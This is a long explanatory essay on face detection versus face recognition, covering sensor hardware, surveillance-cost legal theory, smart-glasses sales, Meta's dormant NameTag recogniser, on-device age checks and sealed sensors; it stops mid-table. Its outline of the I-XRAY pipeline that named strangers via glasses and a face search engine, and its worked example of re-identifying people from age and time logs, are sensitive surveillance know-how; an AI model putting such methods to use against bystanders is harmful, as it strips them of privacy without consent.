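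The board sent each reading as a 39-byte message containing the number of faces and, for up to four of them, a bounding box, a confidence score and an indicator of whether the head was turned towards the sensor. Developers could not retrieve the pictures or load new software onto the board, because Warden wanted self-contained sensors to protect privacy by design.

The Person Sensor could also do face recognition. A developer could enrol up to eight faces, and the sensor then compared the largest face in view with them. If it found a match, it reported a number from 0 to 7. No names or faceprints left the board. Recognition slowed the sensor to about five readings a second but added nothing to the price. The company gave the example of a coffee machine that remembers each person's usual order, and warned developers not to rely on the feature alone for security.

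The Person Sensor is no longer on sale. *Person Sensor by Useful Sensors*, a page from the Australian retailer Core Electronics, lists a module from the Chinese company DFRobot as the replacement. According to DFRobot's specification, *Gravity*, the module can detect up to ten faces at distances of half a metre to three metres, and its power draw works out at 0.33 to 0.5 watts. It detects a person's head and shoulders and reports a score and a position. It also recognises five hand gestures, but the specification lists no way to enrol faces.

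In 2026 the distributor Farnell charged $15 before tax for one module, and RobotPiShop's page *Gravity* listed a price of $17.99. The replacement costs more than the Person Sensor did in 2022, handles more faces and uses more power. At these prices, a drop of a few dollars would hardly affect a shop's decision. The three-metre range probably matters more, since it covers people who stop at the screen but not those on the far side of the pavement.

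### A cost test for police tracking

American lawyers have studied what happens to privacy when surveillance becomes cheap, mainly in cases about the police. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), officers attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed it for 28 days. All nine Supreme Court justices considered this a search under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures by the government. Five thought such long tracking violated a reasonable expectation of privacy, but they gave no clear rule for other cases.

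Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, proposed a rule that relied on cost. Their argument has four premises:

1. Expense and difficulty protect people from surveillance, much as a legal right would.
2. A new technique can remove that protection by making surveillance radically cheaper.
3. When this happens, courts should tighten the legal limits to restore the earlier balance of power.
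4. A tenfold fall in cost is a workable sign that it has happened.

"Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance" concludes that the police violate a reasonable expectation of privacy when they use a technique that cuts the cost of the same surveillance to a tenth or less.

The idea that the cost of surveillance can protect privacy as a legal right does comes from the legal scholar Harry Surden. Justice Samuel Alito took a similar view in *Jones*, writing that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical".

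The idea of restoring a balance comes from *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr, 2011). Kerr imagines a "Year Zero" in which criminals have no cars or telephones and the police have no cameras or fingerprint records. Officers may watch anyone in public but ordinarily need a warrant to search a home. Each new tool gives one side an advantage. Kerr argues that courts tend to strengthen legal protection when a tool makes evidence much easier to obtain, and to weaken it when a tool makes evidence much harder to obtain. For example, the police need a warrant to point a heat-sensing camera at a home, but they can search a car without one. Kerr claims that judges try to restore the balance after major changes, but not that they succeed. He advises the Supreme Court to wait until a technology has stabilised before ruling on it, which can leave people without protection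 in the meantime.

Bankston and Soltani estimated the cost of following one suspect by several methods, starting from about $50 an hour for an FBI agent:

| Method | Per hour, over one day | Per hour, over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert pursuit with five cars | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $113 | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS tracker | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
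| Phone location from Sprint, the cheapest carrier | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 |

The estimates leave out the cost of equipment and of reviewing the data. For GPS, $200 of the $240 pays for agents to fit and remove the tracker.

The rule matches the Supreme Court's decisions. In 1983 the Court allowed the police to follow a beeper on public roads without a warrant. Over 28 days, covert pursuit costs only 2.6 times as much as following a beeper, while following a beeper costs nearly 300 times as much as using GPS.

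However, the result depends on how long the tracking lasts, because fitting a tracker takes the same time regardless. By the same figures, the beeper costs 11 times as much as GPS over a full day but only six times as much over 12 hours, so the shorter period would not meet the tenfold test. Bankston and Soltani admit that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They offer it as one factor among several and apply it only to location tracking.

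In June, the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) held in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conduct a search when they obtain someone's phone location history from Google, even if it covers only two hours. The vote was 6–3, according to UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). The majority repeated that long tracking was once difficult and costly, and that officers can now reconstruct a person's movements easily and cheaply. But it rejected the idea that protection begins only once an intrusion "goes too far". Cost is therefore still part of the Court's reasoning, but the Court has not adopted a numerical threshold.

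### From police tracking to private cameras

The premise that the expense of surveillance protects people also applies to shops. A shop could have hired someone to record who looked at an advert and for how long, but the wages usually made this not worth doing. Local face analysis has removed much of that barrier. Bankston and Soltani compare the cost of each surveillance technique with that of the generation before it, and the module costs far less than a tenth as much as even the cloud service.

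The comparison works less well when the two methods produce different information. A beeper and a GPS tracker both show where a car is, but a module that reports two faces captures only part of what a human observer could record. Shops could already count customers cheaply with an infrared beam across the doorway, so the cost of counting alone may not have fallen much.

The larger change is in estimating ages and checking who looks at the screen, which used to take a human observer. Even the small computer that labels faces costs about 1/380 of the human counter's wage, although its labels may be wrong. Watching someone for fifteen seconds in front of an advert reveals much less about them than tracking their car journeys for a month. An operator could learn more by linking a person's visits to different screens, but that would require face recognition or some other way to tell people apart.

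The premise about courts does not apply to shopkeepers or people wearing camera glasses, because the Fourth Amendment restricts only the government. Kerr's theory also starts from long-standing rules that balance law enforcement against liberty, and shops and passers-by never had comparable rules for a court to restore. Surden addressed his version to policymakers, who can pass laws to replace a practical protection that has disappeared. It can apply to private cameras, but it supports new legislation and does not show that the cameras are already unlawful.

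Blackman (2011), in *Scott Greenfield reviews Orin Kerr’s new article*, quotes the lawyer Scott Greenfield, who objects to Kerr's theory because he thinks the balance should be between the police and citizens, not between the police and criminals. He points out that searches also affect law-abiding people whose cases never become public. Almost everyone in view of an advertising screen is in a similar position, since nobody suspects them of anything.

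### Does the price of the chip matter?

Installation, upkeep and legal risk may cost far more than the chip. If a technician charges $50 an hour, takes two hours to install the module and spends three hours a year maintaining it, the first year costs about $265, or six cents an hour. The module accounts for only 6% of that. The human counter still costs more than 240 times as much, because a person must be paid for every hour of observation, while the module, like the GPS tracker, needs labour only at the start and occasionally afterwards.

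Legal costs could matter more. A $5,000 privacy assessment would add $1.16 an hour to the cost of one screen in its first year. A chain that spread the same assessment over 100 screens would pay about one cent an hour for each. Fixed legal costs therefore deter a single shop more than a large chain, whereas fines that rise with the number of people analysed would affect both. Legislators can set these costs to replace some of the protection that high prices once gave.

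Low prices also make harmless products possible. Useful Sensors suggested using its sensor to wake a kiosk when someone approaches, mute a microphone when nobody is present or keep a fan pointed at the nearest person. Making all face detection ten times as expensive would hurt these uses as well. Most of them require detecting only whether someone is there, or where, without keeping a record. Lower costs let more operators afford both the fan and a screen that logs the age of everyone who passes, so cost is no guide to which uses are harmless. That depends on what the operator learns, what they do with it and whether the subject agreed.

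A more basic objection is that cost was never a principled limit, because a drop in price from $15 an hour doesn't change whether recording a stranger's age is wrong. Bankston and Soltani anticipate the legal form of this objection, which is that their rule treats efficient policing as unconstitutional. They reply that they object only to radical increases in police power without new safeguards.

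The objection is convincing for a single act of watching, but high costs also limited how often people were watched. When the Court decided *Jones*, the FBI had about 3,000 GPS trackers in use. Bankston and Soltani calculate that following as many people covertly on foot or by car would have taken 15,000 agents, more than the 13,785 the bureau employed. The FBI would therefore have had to choose its targets carefully. In *The Cost of Surveillance*, Soltani warns that as the cost approaches zero, outdated laws will be the only remaining limit.

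Still, the expense of watching people protected them unevenly, because a rich operator could always pay for more surveillance. Cost is a better guide to how much surveillance to expect than to whether a particular use is wrong.

### Cameras that people already wear

Installation costs largely disappear when people buy a camera for some other purpose and carry it with them. Collins (2026), in *Your Glasses Shouldn’t Be Able to Dox Me*, puts the price of Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses at about $250 and argues that individuals can now do what once took an institution's resources. If someone wears a pair for four hours a day over two years, with an average of five people in view, the hardware costs 1.7 cents per person-hour, counting the whole price as a cost of watching people. A wearer who bought the glasses to take pictures or make calls would pay extra only for any software and the power to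 run it.

Sales have grown quickly. Meta sold more than seven million pairs in 2025, over three times its total for the previous two years, according to Android Central's *Meta's smart glasses success is getting harder to ignore* (2026). Estimates of growth since then vary with the products that each research firm counts:

- Omdia counted 4.2 million AI glasses shipped in the first half of 2026, as Telecompaper's *Over 4 mln AI glasses ship in H1* (2026) reports. Engage's *Meta guida il mercato degli AI glasses* (2026) gives the increase over a year earlier as 127%.
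- Counterpoint put the growth in AI glasses over the same period at 263%, according to Horne (2026), in *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year*. The firm's own *Global Smart Glasses Model Shipments Tracker* (2026) gives 212% for smart glasses as a whole.
- IDC (2026) estimated that manufacturers shipped 2.25 million smart glasses without displays in the first three months of 2026, compared with 2.7 million in all of 2024.

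All three firms found that shipments had at least doubled in a year and put Meta far ahead of its competitors. In October, however, trend.at's *EssilorLuxottica im dritten Quartal mit mehr Umsatz* (2026) reported that sales of the glasses EssilorLuxottica develops with Meta had slowed after a strong start to the year. The company's wearables revenue still rose by 20%, according to EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026), but that category also includes its Nuance Audio products.

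These figures are an imperfect count of cameras, since Engage reports that Meta has added an audio-only model. They also don't show how many wearers analyse other people's faces. But if the hardware is powerful enough, a manufacturer could add face analysis by updating the software on the glasses or the paired phone, without anyone having to buy or install another camera.

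## How far face detection is from face recognition

It may be true that a system currently detects faces without recognising them. How much this should reassure a passer-by depends on how little work it would take to add recognition, and on what an operator can learn about her without matching her face.

### What recognition adds

An age-estimating screen and a recognition system can share a camera, a detector and an alignment step. To recognise people, a developer adds a faceprint model, a gallery and a rule for comparing faceprints.

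Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *SFace*, treat faceprints as points on a sphere with many dimensions, where only direction matters. The usual measure of how closely two directions agree is cosine similarity:

similarity = Σ *aᵢbᵢ* / (√Σ *aᵢ*² × √Σ *bᵢ*²)

The result is 1 for two lists that point the same way, 0 for lists at right angles and −1 for lists that point in opposite directions. Suppose faceprints had only four numbers and the shop had stored (2, 1, 0, 2) for the woman at the door. Today the camera computes (2, 2, 0, 1) for her and (2, −1, 2, 0) for a stranger. The squares of the numbers in each list add up to 9, so each list has a length of 3.

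- **The woman:** (2×2 + 1×2 + 0×0 + 2×1) / (3×3) = 8/9, or about 0.89
- **The stranger:** (2×2 + 1×(−1) + 0×2 + 2×0) / (3×3) = 3/9, or about 0.33

With a threshold of 0.5, the software matches the woman and rejects the stranger, but at 0.3 it would also match the stranger to her.

Real faceprints are longer. *FaceLiVTv2* (Setyawan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone model that produces faceprints of 512 numbers. If the software has already scaled all the faceprints to the same vector length, comparing two of them takes 512 multiply-adds, and searching through 10,000 people takes about five million. BlazeFace does more than six times as much arithmetic as that search to look for faces in a single frame.

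The faceprint model is the larger addition, but it is still small. *MIRAGE* (2026), a proposal for hiding bystanders in video from smart glasses, lists several candidates. The accuracy figures come from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a benchmark that asks whether two photographs show the same person:

| Faceprint model | Parameters | Operations per face | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileFaceNet | 0.99 million | 220 million | 99.55% |
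| EdgeFace-XS | 1.77 million | 154 million | 99.73% |
| GhostFaceNets | 6.90 million | 270 million | 99.68% |
| FaceNet | 140 million | 1,600 million | 99.63% |

EdgeFace-XS matches the accuracy of FaceNet, a well-known model from 2015, with about one-eightieth of the parameters. It needs two to five times as many operations per face as BlazeFace needs per frame, depending on whether a multiplication and an addition count as one operation or two. At 8 bits per parameter, it would fit in 1.8 megabytes.

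However, the benchmark is easy. MobileFaceNet scored only between 90% and 95% when Neto and colleagues tested it on four ethnic groups. False matches also become more likely as the gallery grows. If one comparison in 10,000 produces a false match, and the errors are independent, a stranger has a 2% chance of matching someone in a gallery of 200 acquaintances and a 63% chance in a gallery of 10,000 people. Going from detection to recognising a few friends is therefore a small step, but reliably naming anyone in a city takes much better models and pictures.

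### Crops and classifiers as a halfway point

An operator who saves face crops but no faceprints can compute faceprints later, even if the crops are small. In *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, Hurtik and Sochor (2026) shrank portraits to 112 by 112 pixels and compressed each to 1,024 bytes. With one common image format, the equal error rate (the rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common) was 0.09% for a standard recognition model and 0.61% for EdgeFace-XS.

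Those were controlled portraits. On everyday pictures, the software missed about 2.9% of genuine matches even with the best compression methods, at a threshold that allowed one false match in 10,000. It would do worse on a face at the shop door, 60 pixels wide and perhaps turned away. But storage is no obstacle, because one such crop for each of the roughly two million people who pass the shop's screen in a year would take up only about 2.1 gigabytes.

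A classifier that outputs only an age may still produce something like a faceprint internally. Its internal list of features describes the face, and two pictures of the same woman will probably give similar lists. Training for age does not train the network to tell two 40-year-old women apart, so the features should be worse for matching than a real faceprint, but it does not force the network to discard the differences either. A supplier could check this for its own product by running the features through an ordinary matching test, and a buyer could ask for the result.

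### NameTag, a recogniser that Meta shipped switched off

Meta's smart glasses rely on the Meta AI phone app, downloaded more than 50 million times, for key features. On 4 June 2026, WIRED revealed in *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* that the app contained an unreleased face recognition system, which Meta internally called NameTag. Core parts had been in the app since January when Meta said in April that it would take "a very thoughtful approach" before introducing any such feature.

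Meta's servers had already delivered three models to customers' phones. One finds faces, one crops them and one converts each crop into a faceprint. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's Threat Lab analysed the app and confirmed that it contained the code. EFF reports that a faceprint is 2,048 numbers long. At four bytes per number, each faceprint would take up about 8 kilobytes, so an index of 1,000 people would take up about 8 megabytes, no more than a few photographs.

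Once activated, the system would have compared each face in the glasses' view with an index of faceprints on the phone and notified the wearer of any match. The app's settings allowed Meta to send updates to that index. The system would also have cropped and indexed the faces it could not match, including those of strangers walking past, and saved them on the phone in a folder marked "pending". A version from May called the feature "Connections" and invited users to remember people they had met, but WIRED could not establish whose faces the index would hold or who would create the profiles.

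At the magazine's request, a security researcher who uses the pseudonym Buchodi also examined the app and got the system to recognise a photograph of the philosopher Michel Foucault, as WIRED later recounted. EFF describes what appears to be the same test, in which the researcher connected the phone to a computer in debug mode, added a face to the index by hand and issued a few commands. According to EFF, the glasses then detected that face when it came into view, which goes further than matching a photograph. On either account, the test shows that the parts worked together, but not how often NameTag would have missed a friend or mistaken a stranger for one. An ordinary user had neither the tools to run the test nor a way to switch NameTag on.

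Meta's vice president of communications, Andy Stone, replied that the company could not explain how the feature would work because it did not exist. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, called the report "incredibly misleading". On 5 June, one day after the report, Meta released a version of the app that removed the recognition software, the code that ran it, the "Person recognized" alert and the folder for unknown faces. WIRED found that only fragments remained, such as a label in a debugging menu and a link that led nowhere. Stone then called the work purely exploratory and said Meta had made no final decision, according to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026).

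Meta had also tried software from another company, Rank One Computing, which makes the ROC algorithms in NIST's age tests. WIRED's *Meta Tapped a Pentagon Supplier to Prototype Face Recognition for Its Glasses* describes a licence that was tied to a test version of the app and covered up to 10 million faceprints. Dormant remnants of Rank One's integration had also reached consumers' phones.

In NameTag, face detection and face recognition are very close in engineering terms. Two of its three models do what any face-detecting camera does. Recognition needed one more model, an index and matching code, which Meta could deliver to phones that people already owned. Meta could also remove them within a day through an app update. Someone standing in front of the glasses would not have seen either change.

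The case provides much less evidence about use, because no version of the system was ever active for users and none of the reports describes a wearer identifying a passer-by with it. Meta had face recognition technology well before 2026, so laws and lawsuits were evidently a greater barrier between detection and recognition than the code was. The company ran face recognition on Facebook photographs for years, then announced in 2021 that it would shut the system down and delete more than a billion faceprints. It paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit by Illinois users and agreed in 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion.

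### Borrowing someone else's gallery

In 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, used Meta's glasses to identify strangers. According to Henkel and Kremer (2024), in *Could Strangers Become a Thing of the Past?*, they spent four days writing the code for their program, I-XRAY. The glasses sent video to a phone through an Instagram livestream. The program detected faces in the video and passed them to online face search engines, chiefly PimEyes, which finds other pictures of the same face on the web. If those pictures led to a name, the program searched public databases for details such as a phone number and a home address.

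The students tried it on people without their knowledge. WBUR (2025) reports that Kashif Hoda was boarding a train at Harvard Square when a young man claimed to recognise him and mentioned his work. Hoda learned how the man had known about him a month later, when the students' video went viral. Nguyen told 404 Media (*Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses*) that the pair would not release the code. The Harvard Library Innovation Lab notes that they instead published instructions for removing one's data from the databases.

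NameTag kept its index on the phone and could recognise only the people in it. I-XRAY relied on the search engine PimEyes, so it could find strangers neither student had met if PimEyes had their pictures, but it didn't work without a connection. PimEyes could therefore refuse access, and it has blocked access from 27 countries. People can also ask PimEyes to leave them out of its results, though Henkel and Kremer report that privacy experts doubt whether anyone can disappear from such engines completely. A demonstration video shows the successes, so it can't be used to judge how often the search failed.

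I-XRAY also shows a gap in the operators' claim. The students' own program detected faces, and another company recognised them. A supplier whose camera crops faces and sends them elsewhere could likewise say truthfully that its own software performs only detection, even though the people in view are eventually identified by name.

### Following a face, and remembering it

Many screens described as only detecting faces also report how long each person looked. To do that, the software has to match faces from one frame to the next. The simplest trackers use position. If a box 60 pixels square moves six pixels to the right between frames, the two boxes share 3,240 of the 3,960 pixels they cover together, an overlap of 82%. The tracker therefore gives the new box the same label as the old one, such as "person 12". It never computes a faceprint, and it cannot recognize person 12 if she leaves the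 view and comes back.

Tracking by position fails when two people cross or someone walks behind a pillar. Some trackers then compare appearance, which engineers call re-identification. They store a list of numbers describing each person and look for a similar list when someone reappears. If the numbers describe a person's coat and build, the software has not recognised a face, although it can still follow that person from camera to camera until they change clothes. Matching numbers that describe the face is face recognition, even if the software deletes them ten seconds later.

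How long the software keeps that list changes what the operator learns. Ten seconds is enough to measure attention, and a day is enough to count unique visitors. After a year, a shop can see that visitor 4,127 comes on Thursdays, stopped coming for a while in March and now brings a child. The same code can do all three if the operator changes the retention time in its settings.

A single card payment in view of the camera lets a shop attach a name to every earlier visit by "visitor 4,127", whom it may have called anonymous because it had no name for her. The shop can also treat her differently without knowing her name, for example by showing her a higher price or alerting a guard.

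Recognizing everyone who passes is technically harder than recognizing a few friends. If 480 people an hour pass the shop's screen for 12 hours a day, and all are new, the gallery holds 172,800 faceprints after 30 days. Even at one false match per million comparisons, the software would wrongly greet about one new passer-by in six as a returning visitor. A stricter threshold would reduce these errors but miss more returning visitors.

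### Narrowing down a campus without a faceprint

A record can point to a person even if the software never compares two faces. Imagine a university with 40,000 students and staff, and a snack machine that logs every customer's estimated age and sex with the time. One entry reads "female, 35 to 44, Tuesday, 10:14". The shares in this table are invented but plausible for a place where most people are young. The last column follows an entry that reads "female, 18 to 24" instead:

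| What the record reveals | Share who fit | Left, aged 35–44 | Left, aged 18–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone on campus | Everyone | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Sex | 1 in 2 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Age band | 4% or 70% | 800 | 14,000 |
| In this building on Tuesday | 1 in 20 | 40 | 700 |
| Near the machine between 10:10 and 10:20 | 1 in 10 | 4 | 70 |

Each of the four labels describes many people, but together they leave only four candidates for the older woman. The younger woman is still one of 70 candidates, because most people on campus are her age. An attribute that is unusual for the setting reveals far more than a common one, so "female, 35 to 44" might reveal little in a shopping centre and a good deal in a lecture building.

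The multiplication assumes that the clues are independent. If the building houses an office that employs many women in their forties, more than four people will fit the clues. The labels can also be wrong. If the software gets the sex right for 95% of faces and the age band for 60%, and the errors are independent, the real customer is among the four only 57% of the time, and in the remaining cases anyone relying on the list would suspect four women who had bought nothing.

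Identifying a person also requires knowing who was in the building. A university often knows this from timetables, door cards or Wi-Fi logs, but an advertising company usually does not. A colleague at the next desk might not need such records.

A cautious operator could record less detail, so that each entry would fit more people. Without the age label, 100 women would fit the entry. If the machine reported only hourly totals, and three in ten of the building's visitors were there during a given hour, 12 women aged 35 to 44 would fit instead of four. A weekly total for the whole campus would reveal almost nothing about any one customer. None of these changes affects whether the machine performs "detection" or "recognition".

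### Whether the distinction still matters

The distinction between detection and recognition is defensible even if the engineering gap is small. A man looking for his ex-partner could use recognition software to identify a woman across the street as her if the software's gallery held her faceprint, but he couldn't do that with a face detector alone. The harm depends on a stored record and on someone's purpose in searching for her, and a rule against all face detection would also ban harmless products.

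Meta relies on a version of this argument, but it distinguishes a gallery of people the wearer knows from a central database. *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Bosworth said in July that blind people mainly ask who is in the room with them, meaning people they know. Veterans with brain injuries had asked for help remembering whom they were talking to. A spokesperson told WIRED that this differed from connecting the glasses to a central database of people, which Meta was not building.

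Those are real benefits, and a gallery of acquaintances could do far less damage than PimEyes. But the gallery could include former partners, and the glasses could pick one of them out of a crowd. The software also computes a faceprint for everyone in view, including strangers, even if the gallery is small. The licence for 10 million faceprints is harder to interpret. Nobody has that many acquaintances, but the limit may have applied to many users' galleries combined.

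The distinction between face detection and face recognition is useful for describing what a system can do to people now, provided that the operator also discloses any stored face crops, detailed logs and outside services. It is a weak basis for trusting what the system will do in the future. An operator who wants people to rely on the distinction could let outsiders check that the device contains no faceprint model, saves no face crops and cannot accept new software. The Person Sensor could not accept new software, but it came with face recognition built in.

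## What keeping the analysis on the device protects

Operators who promise that no picture leaves the device usually offer this as a reason not to worry about privacy. In full, the argument runs:

1. The device analyses every image itself and sends none of them to a server.
2. If an image never reaches a server, nobody can steal it from there, reuse it or demand it from the server's owner.
3. Local processing therefore protects the privacy of the people in the images.

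The second step is sound, but the first needs checking in each case, because a device can both analyse a frame and upload it. The conclusion goes further than the two steps support, since it assumes that copies on servers are the main danger. That may be true for someone proving their age on their own phone, but it is less plausible for the woman at the shop door, because the screen can estimate her age and choose an advert for her without connecting to a server.

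The following table assumes that the images really do stay on the device:

| Threat | Does local processing remove it? | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at a server | Yes, for images | Any results the device uploads, such as ages and times |
| Reuse of images to train other software | Yes, for images | Reuse of the uploaded results |
| Legal demand to the company | Mostly | Demands for the results or for the device itself |
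| The inference itself | No | The software still assigns an age, sex or expression |
| Misuse by the operator | No | The operator still receives the output |
| A later software update | No | An update can start uploading images or add a new task |

Keeping pictures on the device mainly limits how many a single break-in can expose. A thief who gets into a server with a million selfies can take them all, but would have to break into each phone to get the same pictures from a million phones. The company that issues updates can still reach every device at once, as Meta did with NameTag.

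A company also can't hand over images it never received, although the police may still obtain the device or the results. Keeping the analysis on the device doesn't settle whether an operator legally holds an image of a face that stays in memory for a fraction of a second.

The last three threats concern the output and the control of the software, so moving the model from a server to the device doesn't remove them. For example, deleting a frame after 100 milliseconds doesn't delete the record "female, 35 to 44". In *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, Chung and Badhe (2026), two Google employees, make a related point about the AI assistants built into phones and computers, which handle much more data than an age estimator. They write that running a model on the device "limits remote exposure but does not establish privacy", because an assistant may combine data from several apps,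 keep what it derives from that data or pass a task on.

### Whose device it is

Local analysis keeps the picture with whoever owns the device. This works well for a woman unlocking her own phone with her face, but if a shop's screen estimates her age, the picture stays with the shop, and she may want to keep it from the shop. Local processing still avoids giving a second company access to her face, as a server would, but it gives her no control over the picture.

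Legal ownership of the device is only a rough guide to who has that control. These cases differ in who can stop the analysis, who gets the result and who can change the software:

| Case | Who can stop it | Who gets the result | Who can change the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocking one's own phone | The subject | The subject | The phone's maker |
| Selfie age check on one's own phone | The subject, who may then lose access | A website or app | The app's developer |
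| Phone that sorts photographs by face | The phone's owner | The phone's owner | The phone's maker |
| Work laptop that checks attention | The employer | The employer | The employer or a supplier |
| Smart glasses that label faces | The wearer | The wearer | The glasses' maker |
| Advertising screen | The shop | The shop and its suppliers | The software supplier |

An employee may use the laptop all day, but for this purpose it is her employer's device. The phone that sorts photographs protects its owner's album from a server break-in, but it also computes faceprints of the friends in the pictures, who are bystanders and have not been asked. In an age check, the subject holds the camera and decides when to start, but the result goes to somebody else, and she can lose access to the service if she refuses.

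### How a selfie age check works on a phone

Age rules have made this kind of analysis common. Strong age checks for pornography and social media came into full force in the UK on 25 July 2025, according to the Age Verification Providers Association, an industry body. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari, 2026) lists the methods that the British regulator Ofcom accepts, including estimating age from a face, uploading a document, and evidence from a phone, email account or credit card. Australia has required the main social media platforms to keep out under-16s since December 2025. *To Read This, Please Upload Photo ID* (Arroyo, 2026) describes similar laws in Europe and the United States, some of which require a parent's permission instead.

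The chat platform Discord has used its age-check system in Britain and Australia since the end of 2025, as AppleInsider's *Discord age verification not a requirement for every user but still bad* reports. In September 2026 it extended the system worldwide. Discord expects that more than 90% of users will never have to confirm their age, because it sorts them into age groups by signals such as account age and the communities they belong to. Users placed in the wrong group can confirm their age with a video selfie, an identity document, a credit card or another method.

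An on-device selfie check typically takes four steps:

1. The app or website starts a session, and the phone loads the age-estimation model.
2. The camera takes a picture or short video, and the software looks for signs that a live person is in front of it (liveness detection).
3. The model estimates the person's age, and the software compares the estimate with a threshold.
4. The phone sends the outcome to the service and discards the pictures.

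Discord's help pages differ on what leaves the device. One says that "nothing ever leaves your device". Another states more exactly that the face scan stays on the device and that Discord receives the user's age group. An age group reveals far less than a video, but it is still information about a person, and Discord attaches it to an account.

Some on-device age checks send more than the outcome. Incode, an American identity-verification company, launched an on-device product in July 2026, when Discord was testing it. According to Salivio (2026, *Incode launches on-device age checks for platforms*), the product sends the age estimate and metadata that helps detect tampering. Incode says this metadata is minimal and contains nothing that could identify the user.

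The metadata is needed because the phone belongs to the person whose age is being checked. A company that estimates ages on its own server can at least trust the server. If the phone makes the estimate, the company needs evidence that the camera captured a real face and that nobody altered the result. The check becomes less private as the company collects more of this evidence.

*Papers, Please*, a Georgia Tech study of age checks on American websites, analysed the browser code of Yoti, the provider on more than 60% of the sites where the researchers found age checks in Texas and Georgia. Yoti's software ran a small face detector in the user's browser to position the face, then sent the photograph to a server for age estimation. It also collected browser and device details that could probably serve as a fingerprint for recognising the same device again. A company could truthfully advertise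 on-device face detection for such a system even though the selfie leaves the phone. Yoti has disputed the findings and invited an independent audit, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti challenges academic research invites independent audit of age assurance platform*.

*Selfie-based age estimation for adult confirmation in iOS 27.2* (2026), by the anoni.net community, describes an option that Apple introduced in October for users in Britain, Australia, Brazil and Singapore. The user turns their head in four directions in front of the camera. Models on the phone and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's cloud service, both analyse the selfie, and the phone combines the results. Apple says that nobody, including Apple, can access the selfie during analysis and that it keeps no copy. By early November, anoni.net had found neither an error rate from Apple nor an independent report confirming that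 the selfies are deleted.

### What goes wrong

Moving an age estimator onto a phone doesn't make it more accurate. *Age Assurance Online* (Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper, 2026) cites an Australian government trial in which Yoti's software, with a threshold of 18, passed about 25% of 17-year-olds and rejected more than half of 18-year-olds. People can also deceive the checks. Lavermicocca and colleagues examined age checks on adult websites in four European countries and concluded that most methods, including face-based ones, were largely ineffective against cheap and widely available attacks.

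A provider could keep track of who has already tried an age check, to stop teenagers from retrying until they pass. This would reduce privacy because, as Rescorla and colleagues point out, the provider would then hold records of people who failed, many of them children. A provider that wanted stronger proof of a genuine capture could accept only phones whose makers control what software runs on them, but that would exclude people who use other devices and let Apple and Google decide which devices qualify.

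### Compared with uploading a document

A passport establishes age almost exactly, which a face cannot do, but it also reveals a name, a date of birth and a document number to a service that may need to know only whether the holder is an adult. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) warns that giving providers access to such unnecessary data exposes users to leaks and profiling.

Images that stay on the device can't be stolen from a company's server, whereas uploaded documents are deleted only if every company that handles them keeps its promise to do so. Discord's record shows the difference. *Age Verification Using Facial Scans* (Schneier, 2025) reports that in April 2025 a Discord spokesperson said the company's vendor ran the face scan on the device and deleted identity scans after verification. Later that year, a breach at a company working for Discord exposed images of government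 documents, about 70,000 of them according to Anoni.net.

The industry association notes that certified providers in Britain had no major reported security incidents in the first month of the new rules. That period is short, and the figure excludes uncertified companies. Lavermicocca and colleagues also mention investigations of European pornography sites that found age-check systems streaming selfie videos to outside servers. A selfie check therefore has a privacy advantage over a document check only if the selfie stays on the phone. Otherwise the provider receives a picture of the user's face, and Rescorla and colleagues note that it could run the picture through a commercial face search engine to identify the user.

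Discord had this problem with Persona, an identity-verification company it tried out in Britain. According to AdGuard's *Discord delays global age checks rollout after fierce pushback*, the test was not purely local and the data could have been stored for up to seven days, although Persona's chief executive said the company had deleted verified users' data immediately. Users could not have told whether the analysis ran only on their devices. EFF reports that in February 2026 Discord announced that partners offering face-based estimation must run it entirely on the device, and said that Persona "did not meet that bar".

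Services often use both methods, starting with a selfie and asking for a document if the estimate is too close to the threshold. A threshold of 25 stops nearly all adults under 21, so on-device estimation mostly spares older adults from uploading a document. The youngest adults may have to show both their face and their passport.

Some designs, such as zero-knowledge proofs, avoid this choice. Rescorla and colleagues consider these proofs among the most private options. They use cryptography to prove that a phone holds a valid identity document for someone over 18 without revealing anything else about the document or its holder. However, few services support them yet, and people without a suitable document can't use them.

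### Sealed sensors

A phone's owner can at least choose when to open the camera. When someone else installs the camera, the hardware can be built so that even the operator can't access the pictures.

Warden, Stewart and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Sensors*, proposed keeping the analysis in a self-contained module. In an ordinary smart device, the camera, the model and the rest of the program share one memory. Any part of the program, including the part that connects to the internet, might be able to read the images, so an auditor has to examine all of it. The proposed module puts the camera and the model together on their own hardware and passes only the result to the rest of the product. A person detector would have three electrical pins, two for power and one that switches on while somebody is in view.

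The module would have no network connection, and nobody could update its software after installation. Warden and colleagues admit that giving up updates may seem perverse, but they argue that users can't rely on a privacy check if the maker can change the sensor afterwards.

The narrow connection matters because it limits how fast pictures could leak, even from a dishonest module. The Person Sensor, which Warden presented as an attempt at the first commercial product of this kind, sent a 39-byte message about seven times a second. The next table shows how long it would take to smuggle data out if its maker had secretly filled those messages with something else, compared with a single pin that could switch on or off seven times a second:

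| Hidden data | Size | By message | By single pin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faceprint of 512 numbers, 8 bits each | 512 bytes | 2 seconds | 10 minutes |
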